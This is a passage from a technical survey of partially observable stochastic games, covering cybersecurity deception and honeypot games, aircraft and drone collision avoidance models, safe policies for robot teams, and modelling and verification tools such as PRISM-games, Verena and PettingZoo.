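2. A learning algorithm finds equilibrium policies for the attacker and the defender in the simulator.
3. The researchers test these policies on the digital twin.

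In the tests, the players' actions trigger real computing and networking functions, and the defender updates its belief using measurements from the digital twin. The tests can reveal whether a policy relies on errors in the simulator. However, the attacker still follows a policy from the game, so the tests can't show how the defender would cope with an attack that the game leaves out.

Attackers and defenders can also learn without a prepared strategy. Ouwehand's bachelor's thesis, *Adversarial Honeypot Detection and Deployment with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), studies two reinforcement-learning agents in a simulated network. The defender deploys honeypots, and the attacker learns to recognise and avoid them. Because both agents learn at once, as the two rescuers do, each faces an opponent that keeps changing.

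### When the attacker is not the expected one

In the deception game, the equilibrium policy limits the defender's expected loss to 282, even if the attacker reasons badly, has a wrong belief about the detection system or doesn't want to maximise the damage. A defender who knew about an attacker's mistakes could do better by exploiting them.

The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker has options the model leaves out. Horák, for example, assumes that blocking removes the attacker from the whole network. He argues that less reliable blocking would make deception even more attractive in comparison. That may be true, but the actual loss could exceed 282 if blocking were less reliable.

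In the honeypot game, the defender places the honeypots to protect one particular machine, and the guarantee applies only to the cost of reaching that machine. An attacker who wants a different machine may find an easy route to it. Khakpour and Parker also assume a single attacker and a defender who notices every observable action immediately, so a delayed alert could make their policies less effective.

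Assuming that one player has full information also has a drawback. Horák illustrates this with a version of poker in which players can pay to see each other's cards. A player who assumes that the opponent already knows all the cards sees no harm in accepting the money, although revealing the cards is usually a serious mistake. Similarly, a defender who assumes that the attacker knows everything about the network's past sees no benefit in keeping that information secret.

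In a more realistic model, the defender would be unsure which machines the attacker controls, and the attacker would be unsure whether the defender had noticed. Badings and colleagues wrote in 2023 that realistic POSGs remained largely intractable. Even a network of 20 machines is still far larger than what solvers have handled for games with uncertainty on both sides.

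## Air traffic, collision avoidance and robot teams

Lists of POSG applications often name air traffic control and robotics alongside cybersecurity, but the evidence for the first two is thinner. For cybersecurity, Badings and colleagues cite the 2017 study of deceiving an intruder, which solves an actual POSG. For air traffic control, they cite a general textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and for robotics, a 2009 paper by Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas on planning a robot's movements from logical formulas. *Safe Policies for Factored Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) had already made the same claim with the same two references, and Jansen is also an author of the work by Badings and colleagues.

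Explicit POSG models of air traffic are rare. *Graph Attention Multi-Agent Fleet Autonomy for Advanced Air Mobility* (2023) defines one for fleets in advanced air mobility, which includes air taxis and delivery drones. It uses a POSG instead of a Dec-POMDP so that each agent can act in its own interest. Most other studies treat the other aircraft as random, give every aircraft the same policy, or assume that all agents see the full state. Robotics has clearer examples, including Carr and colleagues' games.

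### An encounter as a POSG

An encounter between aircraft fits the definition of a POSG well. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), small drones follow fixed routes over a city and avoid each other by changing speed. The table is based on this model and adapts the three speed commands and the delay penalty from *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026).

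| Component | In an encounter between drones |
|---|---|
| **Agents** | The drones |
| **States** | Every drone's position, heading, speed, distance to its destination and previous action |
| **Actions** | Slow down, keep the current speed or speed up |
| **Transitions** | Movement along the routes at the chosen speeds |
| **Observations** | The drone's own state, and the positions, headings and speeds that nearby drones broadcast, possibly with errors |
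| **Rewards** | A large penalty for coming too close to another drone and a small one for departing from the desired speed |

In this model, drones have a "near mid-air collision" when they pass within 100 metres of each other. The paper on speed commands also defines two earlier warning stages: a "conflict", when the aircraft will come too close if they continue as they are, and a "loss of separation", when they already have.

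### Random, cooperative or self-interested traffic

The main modelling choice is how to treat the other aircraft. Suppose two aircraft are on crossing paths, and each can give way or continue. Giving way always prevents a collision, but the aircraft that does so receives a penalty of 4 for the delay. If neither gives way, they have a near mid-air collision with probability 0.1. A near collision carries a penalty of 100 for each aircraft, so the expected penalty is 10 each.

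An aircraft that treats the other's choice as random faces a single-agent problem. It should give way if it expects the other to continue with a probability above 0.4, because continuing then costs more on average than the 4 it costs to give way. But if both aircraft choose this way from the same estimate, they both give way or both continue, and the estimate is wrong. If they share a goal, they can agree in advance on who gives way. If each minimizes only its own costs, the game has three equilibria. In two, one aircraft always gives way and the other always continues. In the third, each continues with probability 0.4.

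| Model | What the aircraft do | Chance that neither gives way | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Other aircraft is random, continues with probability 0.9** | Both give way | 0 | 8 |
| **Other aircraft is random, continues with probability 0.3** | Both continue | 1 | 20 |
| **Team with an agreed order** | One gives way | 0 | 4 |
| **Team with one shared random policy** | Each continues with probability 0.2 | 0.04 | 7.2 |
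| **Own interests, unequal equilibrium** | One gives way | 0 | 4 |
| **Own interests, equal equilibrium** | Each continues with probability 0.4 | 0.16 | 8 |

A public coin toss could decide which aircraft gives way. This would be a correlated equilibrium with an expected cost of 2 for each aircraft. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes methods for finding fair equilibria, in which the players' rewards differ as little as possible.

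Surveillance errors add private information. If one aircraft's radar wrongly indicates a collision risk of only 0.02, its expected loss from continuing, given that reading, is at most 2, so a self-interested aircraft will continue whatever the other does. If the other's radar gives the same wrong reading, neither gives way.

Airliners use the single-agent approach. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) describes the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which dates from the 1980s and separates aircraft vertically. Its successor, ACAS X, is based on a POMDP. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) explains that an aircraft's sensors can't locate an intruder exactly, so the system works with a belief about the encounter. Negative rewards discourage actions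 that lead to near mid-air collisions.

A POMDP policy for one aircraft doesn't by itself ensure that two aircraft with the same system choose compatible manoeuvres. The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* lists separate work on coordination, including coordination tables for unmanned aircraft.

In *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024), the aircraft has unreliable sensors and doesn't know the probabilities of the intruder's future paths, so it plans for the worst case. Every action carries a penalty of 1, and a crash adds another 100. The problem is a robust POMDP and can therefore be written as a zero-sum POSG against nature.

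Cooperative models are common in research on drones and air taxis. *Separation Assurance in Urban Air Mobility Systems using Shared Scheduling Protocols* (2025) uses a Dec-MDP with deterministic movements and observations. The aircraft follow a shared protocol for using bottlenecks, which serves the same purpose as the agreed order in the table.

In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026), all drones apply one learned policy to their local observations, even when their GPS positions are wrong or falsified by an attacker. Each drone has its own destination, so their interests can differ, but the shared policy makes them behave like a team. Drones that observe different things can still act differently. For example, the policy might let the drone closer to a crossing go first. But training with a shared policy doesn't show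 how the drones would cope with another operator's drones that never give way.

In some models, each aircraft has its own interests but no private information. *Collision Avoidance of Two Autonomous Quadcopters* (2016) presents a one-shot game in which the drones choose altitudes. In *Reducing Collision Risk in Multi-Agent Path Planning* (2022), each commercial flight solves its own MDP, and the flights affect each other through the risk of collision. This is a potential game, so a planner can look for an equilibrium by minimising a single function instead of computing each flight's best response in turn.

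### How pilots respond to advisories

Lee and Wolpert (2011), in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters*, come closer to a full POSG. They point out that pilots rarely follow an advisory exactly, although the system relies on them to do so. Pilots also consider their instruments and what they can see outside. In Lee and Wolpert's model, each pilot therefore has private observations as well as separate rewards, and the equipment and aircraft behave stochastically.

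A level-$K$ pilot in the model expects the other to reason at level $K-1$, much like an agent in an interactive POMDP, so the model doesn't assume that the pilots play an equilibrium. Lee and Wolpert cite experiments in which people typically reasoned at a level between 1 and 2.

Pilots also have little time to decide. In the model, a pilot draws $M$ possible moves at random, estimates the reward of each from $M'$ simulated outcomes, and picks the one with the highest estimate. If the pilot draws three times from five equally likely moves, the best move is among those drawn with probability $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$. With $M = 1$ the pilot acts at random, and with very large $M$ and $M'$ the pilot responds perfectly to the expected behaviour of the other pilot. TCAS gives only vertical advisories, so Lee and Wolpert use simulated encounters to examine whether horizontal ones would help.

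### A game between two collision avoidance systems

In *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) study two aircraft, each with a collision avoidance system based on neural networks, called VerticalCAS. They built their solver on PRISM-games, a program for analysing stochastic games. Every second, each VerticalCAS receives the aircraft's relative altitude, their climb rates and the time until they lose horizontal separation, then issues one of nine advisories. Each advisory offers the pilot two vertical accelerations, and the pilot may also choose not to accelerate. The state records how much each pilot trusts the system, on a scale from 1 to 4. Trust tends to rise when the pilot follows an advisory and fall when the pilot ignores one.

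The neural networks reduce the situation to an advisory, but the pilots' policies can depend on the full state, including the other pilot's trust, so this game is not a POSG. Yan and colleagues leave the version with partial information to future work.

They find equilibrium policies bring the aircraft to a safe distance sooner than a zero-sum analysis suggests. Suppose both aircraft fly level at the same altitude and can accelerate up or down at 8 feet per second squared. If one climbs and the other descends, they are 128 feet apart vertically after four seconds. If the second pilot wanted a collision and correctly guessed and matched the first pilot's manoeuvre, the vertical distance would stay at 0.

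In a second experiment, the rewards also depend on trust and fuel use, and the aircraft aim for a vertical distance of 200 feet. The last two columns show the size of the game with no uncertainty about how trust changes and with the most uncertainty tested.

| Seconds until loss of horizontal separation | Vertical distance reached | Advisories ignored | States, no uncertainty | States, most uncertainty |
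|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 feet | 0% | 100 | 251 |
| 3 | 123 feet | 0% | 836 | 3,174 |
| 4 | 199 feet | 20–25% | 6,997 | 36,639 |

With two or three seconds left, the pilots always follow the advisories. With four, they can ignore some to save fuel and still get within a foot of the target. Two seconds are still too few to avoid a near mid-air collision, defined in this study as a separation of less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally. The drone study counts any pass within 100 metres horizontally, so the two studies' safety results are not directly comparable.

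The number of states grows roughly tenfold with each extra second the game covers. Building the largest game took 25 minutes, although it covers only four seconds and neither pilot has private information.

Yan and colleagues also show that the usual method of working backwards from the last step can choose a very bad equilibrium. In a simplified version of their example, the first agent can end the game with 1 for itself and −99 for the second agent, or continue to a stage with two good equilibria. One gives the agents 0 and 8, and the other gives them 5 and 2. A planner who works backwards picks the equilibrium with 0 and 8 because its total is higher. But the first agent would then get 0 by continuing and 1 by ending the game, so it ends the game, for a total of −98. If the planner had picked the equilibrium with 5 and 2, the first agent would have continued, for a total of 7.

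The algorithm starts from the solution found by working backwards, then improves the decisions along one course of play at a time while keeping all others fixed. This never lowers the total reward, but the result may not be optimal. In a test where two cars had six moves to park, working backwards sometimes left one car without a space, while the new algorithm parked both.

### Robot teams

Robot teams motivated some of the earliest approximate methods for POSGs. In 2004, Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues argued that robots with partial information can't simply run single-agent methods in parallel. Their method approximates a POSG as a series of small Bayesian games. They tested it on a simple problem for which they could also construct the full POSG, and on more complex problems inspired by robotics.

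In a follow-up paper, Emery-Montemerlo and the same co-authors grouped histories if each possible action had a similar predicted reward across them. This grouping greatly reduced computation while keeping the policy close to optimal, and they used it to control robots in real time.

Emery-Montemerlo's thesis applies the method to robotic games of tag, first in simulation and then with physical robots. The robots can also communicate during play if the expected benefit justifies the bandwidth. In the two-rescuer problem, the expected benefit of radioing one signal to the other rescuer would be 6 if the penalty for splitting up is 20, but only 0.64 if the penalty is 2.

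### Safe policies against an opponent

The 2004 method is for robots with a common reward. Carr and colleagues instead study one robot with partial information and an opponent that sees everything. The robot has to maximise its expected reward while never entering unsafe states, whatever the opponent does. This problem is undecidable in general, so they look for games in which reward and safety depend on different parts of the state.

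In one of their examples, a delivery drone has to stay within sight of a balloon without hitting it. The drone doesn't know its own location in the city, but it can see where the balloon is relative to itself. The method relies on two assumptions:

- **Reward:** The drone's rewards and noisy observations depend only on features that the opponent can't change, such as the drone's location.
- **Safety:** Whether a state is safe depends only on features that the drone can see, such as the balloon's relative position.

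The method first ignores the hidden features, which leaves a stochastic game with a visible state. An optimisation program then computes a "permissive policy", which lists safe actions in each state while ruling out as few actions as possible. The method restricts the drone to these actions, drops the features that concern only the opponent, and solves the remaining POMDP to maximise the reward.

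Carr and colleagues also tested a sample-collecting robot inspired by the helicopter that accompanied a Mars rover. The robot's battery lasts five steps, and every five steps the opponent can change which of two charging stations works. The robot gains 25 points for sampling a good target, loses 25 for sampling a bad one and loses 1 for each action. Its sensor identifies targets correctly with probability 0.8. One target is three steps from the working charger, so the permissive policy rules out the six-step round trip, which is one step more than the battery allows. The full game has 672 combinations of features, but the method needs only a POMDP with 56 states and a visible game with 84. Carr and colleagues ran the policy on a physical robot, with simulated sensor readings for the targets.

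In the third task, a self-driving car sees only the traffic lights directly ahead, and the opponent is a pedestrian. One safety rule forbids the car from driving straight twice in a row near the pedestrian. Another forbids it from letting the pedestrian stay behind it for two turns, long enough for the pedestrian to read the number plate. The table gives the size of the two simpler problems and the total computing time.

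| Task | States in the POMDP | States in the visible game | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 5 × 5 grid | 1,729 | 8 | 2.5 minutes |
| Drone, 40 × 40 grid | 663,229 | 48 | 7 hours |
| Sampling robot | 56 | 84 | 1.4 seconds |
| Car, 3 × 3 grid, number plate rule | 26,244 | 1,048 | 6 minutes |
| Car, 4 × 4 grid, speeding rule | 262,144 | 226 | 84 minutes |

Solving the POMDP takes almost all of the time. For comparison, Carr and colleagues solved the drone problem without splitting it, with a balloon that moved at random. This took eight times as long on a 15 × 15 grid and exceeded the limit of about 28 hours on a 25 × 25 grid. They did not compare their method with other POSG solvers because the models were too large.

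The safety guarantee is convincing if the assumptions hold, because every remaining action is safe against every move in the model. Carr and colleagues also say that the policy earns the highest possible reward among safe policies, but this is doubtful. The balloon can change which of the drone's actions are safe, even though it can't move the drone. If the balloon hovers over one corner of a large grid, the drone can't safely reach a target in the opposite corner. The POMDP leaves out the balloon and predicts 12.35 steps for a delivery on the 5 × 5 grid, whereas the model with a randomly moving balloon predicts 26.11.

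"Shielding" restricts an agent to safe actions, and it is harder for a team. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow door and collide only if both go through at once. A central controller could forbid only that combination and allow the other three, in which one or both robots wait. But if the robots act separately, each needs its own list of allowed actions. Every combination from the two lists must be safe, so one robot must always wait.

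Local shields of this kind can be too cautious. In an experiment in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026), agents under a very strict shield did only slightly better than random agents, even after training, because they could hardly move. The best agents had a less restrictive shield, added either during training or afterwards.

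## Tools for modelling, simulating and checking

Most of the solvers described so far are research programs for one type of game. Other software lets users define their own models and check them, simulate them or compute policies for them. A tool for general POSGs needs to support hidden information, chance, and several agents with their own aims, but most tools lack support for at least one of these.

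### PRISM-games

PRISM-games is a model checker for stochastic games, which means it automatically computes whether, or with what probability, a model satisfies a formally stated property. A PRISM-games model consists of modules, which contain variables and rules for changing them. The following fragment describes the first node in the channel problem, where two nodes share a channel and messages collide if both send at once.

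```
csg
player node1 buffer1 endplayer
player node2 buffer2 endplayer

module buffer1
  full1 : bool init true;
  [wait1] full1 -> true;
  [wait1] !full1 -> 0.9:(full1'=true) + 0.1:(full1'=false);
  [send1,wait2] full1 -> 0.9:(full1'=true) + 0.1:(full1'=false);
  [send1,send2] full1 -> true;
endmodule

rewards "messages"
  [send1,wait2] true : 1;
  [wait1,send2] true : 1;
endrewards
```

The first line declares a concurrent stochastic game, in which players move simultaneously. Each line in the module that starts with square brackets is a "guarded command". It applies when the actions in the brackets are taken and the condition before the arrow holds. The part after the arrow gives the new values and their probabilities. The third command, for example, applies if the first node has a message and sends it while the second node waits. The first node then has a new message with probability 0.9.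 The second node's module is the same, except that the node numbers are swapped and the probability of a new message is 0.1.

The user then writes a property, such as this one:

```
<<node1:node2>>max=? (R{"messages"}[C<=4] + R{"messages"}[C<=4])
```

It stands for an equilibrium in which each node maximises the expected number of messages that get through in four steps. If there are several equilibria, PRISM-games looks for one with the highest total reward.

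In this model, the expected number of messages is 3.97. The best policies in the original POSG achieve only 3.89 because the nodes can't observe each other's buffers. In PRISM-games, all players observe the whole state, so the second node can observe when the first has nothing to send and use the channel instead.

PRISM-games extends the model checker PRISM, whose website lists three types of supported games: turn-based games, concurrent games and turn-based games with real-time clocks. None of them has hidden information. *PRISM-games 3.0*, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, describes the release that added simultaneous moves, equilibria and real time.

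### Properties and strategies

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, explain the logic used to express such properties. The basic formulas in this logic describe how play unfolds. For example, "F goal" means that play eventually reaches a goal state, and "¬hazard U goal" means that it does so without entering a hazard first. The operator P gives the probability that such a formula holds, and R gives an expected reward.

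A program can use the same property for verification or for strategy synthesis. In verification, it checks whether the property holds whatever policy an agent follows. In strategy synthesis, it looks for one policy that makes the property true. For example, a robot might reach its goal with probability 0.9 under one policy and never reach it under another. If the property requires a probability of at least 0.8, synthesis would succeed but verification would fail.

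In a game, the property also specifies which players pursue it. A zero-sum property describes the best result these players can guarantee against all the others. For example, in repeated rock-paper-scissors, a player can maximise the chance of winning a round before the opponent does. PRISM-games finds that the player should choose each action with probability 1/3 and presents the strategy as a graph of states and choices.

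An example from the PRISM website shows what an equilibrium strategy can look like. Two users share a wireless channel. Each has enough energy for two transmissions and wants both to succeed. A transmission succeeds with probability 0.9 if only one user transmits. If both transmit, both succeed with probability 0.75 and otherwise both fail. In the equilibrium, the second user goes first, and the first user waits until the second has succeeded twice or can no longer do so. Each therefore reaches its goal with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If they had only two steps, both would have to transmit each time, and the probability would fall to $0.75^2 = 0.5625$.

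PRISM-games can also choose between equilibria by fairness. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give an example in which three cars meet at an intersection, and the middle car's path crosses those of the other two. A car that gets through safely earns 5 and a car that gives way loses 5, but each car loses 10 if all three give way. In the equilibrium with the highest total, the middle car always gives way, and the cars earn 5, −5 and 5. In the fairest Nash equilibrium, their payoffs are almost equal, but each loses more than 9 on average because all three usually give way. A shared random signal avoids this by letting the middle car go half the time and the other two go the rest of the time. In this correlated equilibrium, each car's average payoff is 0.

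### Uncertain probabilities

In 2026, *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* extended PRISM-games to allow intervals in place of exact probabilities. The extension adds nature as an opponent that chooses a value from each interval, much as in a robust POMDP. In a zero-sum game, nature and player 2 act as one player because both see the state, and the result is what player 1 can guarantee. When the players' rewards are not opposed, nature becomes a third player that tries to minimise their total reward.

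The extension looks for policies that form an equilibrium for every possible choice of probabilities. Such policies may not exist, even if the game has an equilibrium for each choice. For example, suppose a player can either take 0.5 or bet on a coin that pays 1 if it lands heads. Taking 0.5 is better if the probability of heads is 0.4, but betting is better if it is 0.6, so no policy is a best response in both cases.

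Each transition must also either be impossible or have an interval whose lower limit is above zero, so an interval from 0 to 0.1 is not allowed. In tests on large benchmarks, checking zero-sum games with intervals performed about as well as checking games with exact probabilities. The extension doesn't add hidden information.

### PRISM and Storm for a single agent

PRISM itself supports hidden information, but only for one agent. According to PRISM's *Partially Observable Models*, users list the variables the agent can see, and the rest are hidden. They can also reveal only partial information about a variable, such as whether a number is positive. The state determines the observation, so a noisy signal needs its own variable. For the lone rescuer, the signal would be visible and the victim's location hidden.

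PRISM can compute the highest or lowest probability of reaching a target, with or without conditions on the path to it, and the expected reward before reaching it. The agent must be able to see whether it has reached the target. PRISM therefore does not allow a property such as "the rescuer is at the victim's door" if the victim's location stays hidden. The modeller can instead add a visible variable that records whether the rescuer has found the victim after opening a door.

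PRISM's method covers the beliefs with a grid and computes values only at the grid points. *Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems* describes how this gives lower and upper bounds, which the user can tighten by refining the grid. Suppose the rescuer must open a door now and earns 1 for the correct one. With grid points only at beliefs of 0 and 1, where the rescuer knows the victim's location, interpolation gives a value of 1 for every belief in between. This upper bound is valid but loose at 0.5, where the true value is 0.5. Adding a grid point at 0.5 makes the interpolation exact everywhere.

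No algorithm can solve every problem of this kind, but the bounds are often precise in practice. *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Systems* reports this for case studies including wireless network scheduling and a device that prevents secret communication channels.

Storm, another probabilistic model checker, supports partially observable Markov models and can read models written in PRISM's language. Version 1.13.0 appeared in May 2026. Storm's list of supported models includes no games, so like PRISM it can check a POMDP but not a POSG.

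### Players that see through a neural network

In *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, Yan, Santos and colleagues combine all three features in a limited form. They study one-sided zero-sum games in which the first player perceives the world through a neural network and the second sees everything. Positions are continuous, but the network sorts them into a finite number of "percepts", such as "pedestrian likely to cross".

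A computer can't store a separate value for each of infinitely many positions, but the type of network used here divides the space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and all points in a region produce the same percept. Yan and colleagues assume that rewards and movements can also be described by regions. The lower bound can then be built from functions that are constant on each region, which replace the vectors used in a finite game.

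To look one step ahead, the algorithm may have to divide the regions further. For example, suppose a robot moves 2 metres per step along a corridor, and its network outputs "near the end" once it is more than 6 metres along. From any position beyond 4 metres, the robot will get this output after its next step, so the algorithm splits the first 6 metres at the 4-metre mark. Looking ahead another step adds a split at 2 metres. With two players moving in a plane, there are four coordinates and many more regions.

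The rest of the method is a version of heuristic search value iteration that represents the first player's belief as a weighted list of possible positions.

In one case study, a car approaches a crossing. A network trained on real traffic videos classifies a pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross, based on the pedestrian's last two positions. The car can brake, keep its speed or accelerate, and the pedestrian can cross or turn back. The modelled pedestrian sees everything and wants a collision, so a safe policy is safe against any pedestrian the model allows. The solver often found safe policies when the network detected the pedestrian's intention early. In one case of late detection, it found no policy that was always safe.

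The second case study is a pursuit in a square area divided into nine cells. The pursuer earns 100 whenever both players are in the same cell, and play then continues. The pursuer's network estimates only which cell the pursuer is in. Yan and colleagues compared a precise network with a coarser one that often places the pursuer in the wrong cell. With the coarser network, the pursuer avoids some moves because it wrongly believes they would take it out of the area. The evader exploits this by hiding in cells that the pursuer won't visit.

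The next table gives results from the longer version of the paper, *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023). The highest possible value is what the first player would earn by capturing the evader at every step or never hitting the pedestrian.

| Game | Discount factor | Highest possible value | Lower bound | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
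| One pursuer | 0.7 | 333 | 5.07 | 9.18 | 15 |
| One pursuer | 0.7 | 333 | 5.28 | 6.63 | 120 |
| One pursuer | 0.9 | 1,000 | 22.4 | 58.9 | 120 |
| One pursuer, coarse network | 0.99 | 10,000 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 3 |
| Two pursuers | 0.7 | 333 | 14.1 | 39.9 | 120 |
| Car and pedestrian | 0.7 | 667 | 621 | 667 | 120 |
| Car and pedestrian | 0.8 | 1,000 | 806 | 1,000 | 120 |

Only the game with the coarse network converged within the two-hour limit, because fewer regions were reachable. The pursuer's poor perception made this game easier to solve, but its value was only about a third of one capture. In the other games, progress slowed as the solver stored more functions. For the first game, it completed 169 rounds in 15 minutes but only 95 more in the remaining 105 minutes.

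The bounds are valid no matter when the program stops, so a user can still rely on the lower one. But the solver is a prototype written in Python, and its operations on regions take a lot of computation. *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception* (2024) uses the same model but computes strategies during play.

### Hidden information without chance

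Some tools use no probabilities. A controller plays against an environment that can make any move the rules allow, and the controller must succeed in every case. Its belief is the set of states that are still possible. Such a model suits a sensor with an error of at most one metre, but not the rescuer's signal, which is correct with probability 0.8. Without probabilities, the rescuer knows only that the signal may be right or wrong, so the signal is useless.

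*Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) presents Verena, a tool for games in which the controller must stay safe forever. Both the states and the actions can be continuous. The main idea is to work out what the controller needs to remember before deciding how it should act.

In their example, a robot flies towards a wall with two openings, one at altitudes between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. The robot doesn't know its altitude. Early in the flight, a beacon reports the altitude with an error of exactly +1 or −1, and the robot never learns which. It can then climb or descend by up to 1 per step.

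The robot can always get through the wall by remembering one number, $w$, which is the beacon's report plus all later changes in altitude. Its true altitude is either $w - 1$ or $w + 1$. If it steers $w$ to 1.5, it is at 0.5 or 2.5, and there is an opening at both altitudes. Remembering only that its altitude is between $w - 1$ and $w + 1$ would not be enough, because that range includes part of the wall.

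Verena finds such a memory in two phases. It first explores short plays and computes what the controller could know after each one. After different beacon reports, the possible altitudes have the same form but different numbers, so Verena replaces the numbers with a variable. In the second phase, it treats the memory as a visible state and solves the resulting game. If this fails, it explores longer plays and tries again.

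Pan and colleagues tested Verena on 30 problems, with a five-minute limit for each. It solved 29 of them, with a median time of 15.6 seconds. Ten of the 30 have no safe policy, and for these Verena has to prove that none exists.

| Type of problem | Problems | Solved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flight | 6 | 6 | 20.2 seconds |
| Robot navigation | 10 | 10 | 26.2 seconds |
| Spacecraft landing | 4 | 4 | 60.4 seconds |
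| Network congestion | 10 | 9 | 3.8 seconds |

An earlier tool, SPIAR, can only handle a finite number of actions and considers each one explicitly. In tests with increasing numbers of actions, SPIAR exceeded the time limit on the larger versions of two of three problems, while Verena stayed well below it on all three. If Verena finishes, its answer is always correct, but it may run forever because the general problem is undecidable. In the tests, the successful memories were simple, with a median of two variables besides the latest observation.

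In *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability*, Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) start from a logical formula instead of a model of the world. The formula describes a task that the controller must finish, but some of the formula's inputs are hidden from it. The controller may stop only when the formula is true for all possible values of the hidden inputs.

Their example has three variables that are true or false at each step: a visible input $i$, a hidden input $u$ and an output $o$ that the controller sets after seeing $i$. If $u$ is true at the last step, $o$ must have matched $i$ at least once. If $u$ is false at the last step, $i$ or $o$ must have been true at least once. A controller that saw $u$ could finish in one step by meeting the condition that applies, but because $u$ is hidden, the controller has to meet both. If $i$ is false at the first step, no single output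 meets both, so the controller needs a second step.

Earlier tools computed everything the controller might know before looking for a winning strategy. Alon and colleagues' tool does both at once and stops as soon as it finds a strategy. On three sets of problems designed with hidden inputs, it was 28 to 127 times as fast as the better of two earlier tools. Most of this speedup comes from a more compact way of representing what the controller knows. Doing both steps at once contributed a factor of 17 on one set but only about 1.2 on the other two. The tool is available in version 2.15 of Spot, a software library for logic and automata.

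### Simulation libraries

Simulators can handle hidden information, several agents and chance together, because they have to play out only one course of events at a time. PettingZoo, a Python library by Terry and colleagues, gives learning algorithms a standard interface to many multi-agent environments.

In their 2021 paper on the library, Terry and colleagues object to using the POSG as a basis for such software. In a POSG, all agents act at once and then receive their rewards. This is awkward for games like chess, where players need dummy actions when it is not their turn. It can also hide mistakes, because the code for a simultaneous step usually processes the agents one after another. Suppose two robots reach for the last battery at the same moment. A POSG must specify the probability that each robot gets it. A program that processes the robots in order always gives it to the first,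 perhaps without the programmer noticing.

PettingZoo uses the "agent environment cycle", in which agents act one at a time and the environment can also take a turn. Each agent receives an observation before it acts, and rewards can arrive after any turn. This makes the order of events explicit, but not necessarily fair.

Terry and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent, much as simultaneous games and turn-based games with hidden choices can imitate each other. Since both models can express the same games, the objection is only about how easy the model is to program correctly. PettingZoo also offers an interface with simultaneous steps.

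OpenSpiel, a library from DeepMind, represents games as trees with chance moves and the information available to each player. It supports turn-based and simultaneous play. It includes learning environments and algorithms such as counterfactual regret minimisation, and it can compute how exploitable a policy is. This makes it well suited to games like Kuhn poker, where the tree is small enough to search completely.

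POSGGym is closer to the formal definition of a POSG. Its environments come with models that a planner can query, for example to sample possible outcomes of a joint action in a given state. It also provides ready-made policies for the other agents, so researchers can test how well an agent copes with unfamiliar partners or opponents.

### Planning software

The MADP toolbox is a C++ library for planning with several agents. It can represent POSGs with separate rewards, but most of its planning algorithms are for Dec-POMDPs. It includes standard test problems and a file format for describing new ones.

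POGTGolog, a programming language by Finzi and Lukasiewicz, extends the logic-based language Golog with planning in POSGs. A programmer writes part of a plan and leaves the rest open. For the rescuers, a program might require each to listen once and then choose a door, without specifying which one. The interpreter fills in the open choices so that the agents' policies form a Nash equilibrium. The agents act as a team, but they may have different initial beliefs and different rewards. A detailed program leaves fewer policies to search, but it may also rule out the best ones.

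The table compares the tools. Only the neural perception prototype combines checking with all three features, and it requires one player to see everything.

| Tool | Hidden information | Agents | Chance | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-games | No | Several, any rewards | Yes | Checking properties and computing strategies |
| PRISM-games with intervals | No | Several, any rewards | Yes, with uncertain probabilities | Computing worst-case guarantees |
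| PRISM and Storm | Yes | One | Yes | Checking POMDPs |
| Neural perception prototype | For one player | Two, opposed rewards | Yes | Bounding the value |
| Verena | For the controller | A controller and its environment | No | Finding safe controllers |
| Spot's synthesis tool | For the controller | A controller and its environment | No | Finding controllers that complete a task |
| PettingZoo | Yes | Several, any rewards | Yes | Simulation for learning |
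| OpenSpiel | Yes | Several, any rewards | Yes | Learning and solving game trees |
| POSGGym | Yes | Several, any rewards | Yes | Simulation for learning and planning |
| MADP toolbox | Yes | Several, mainly teams | Yes | Planning |
| POGTGolog | Yes | A team, possibly with different rewards | Yes | Completing partly written plans |
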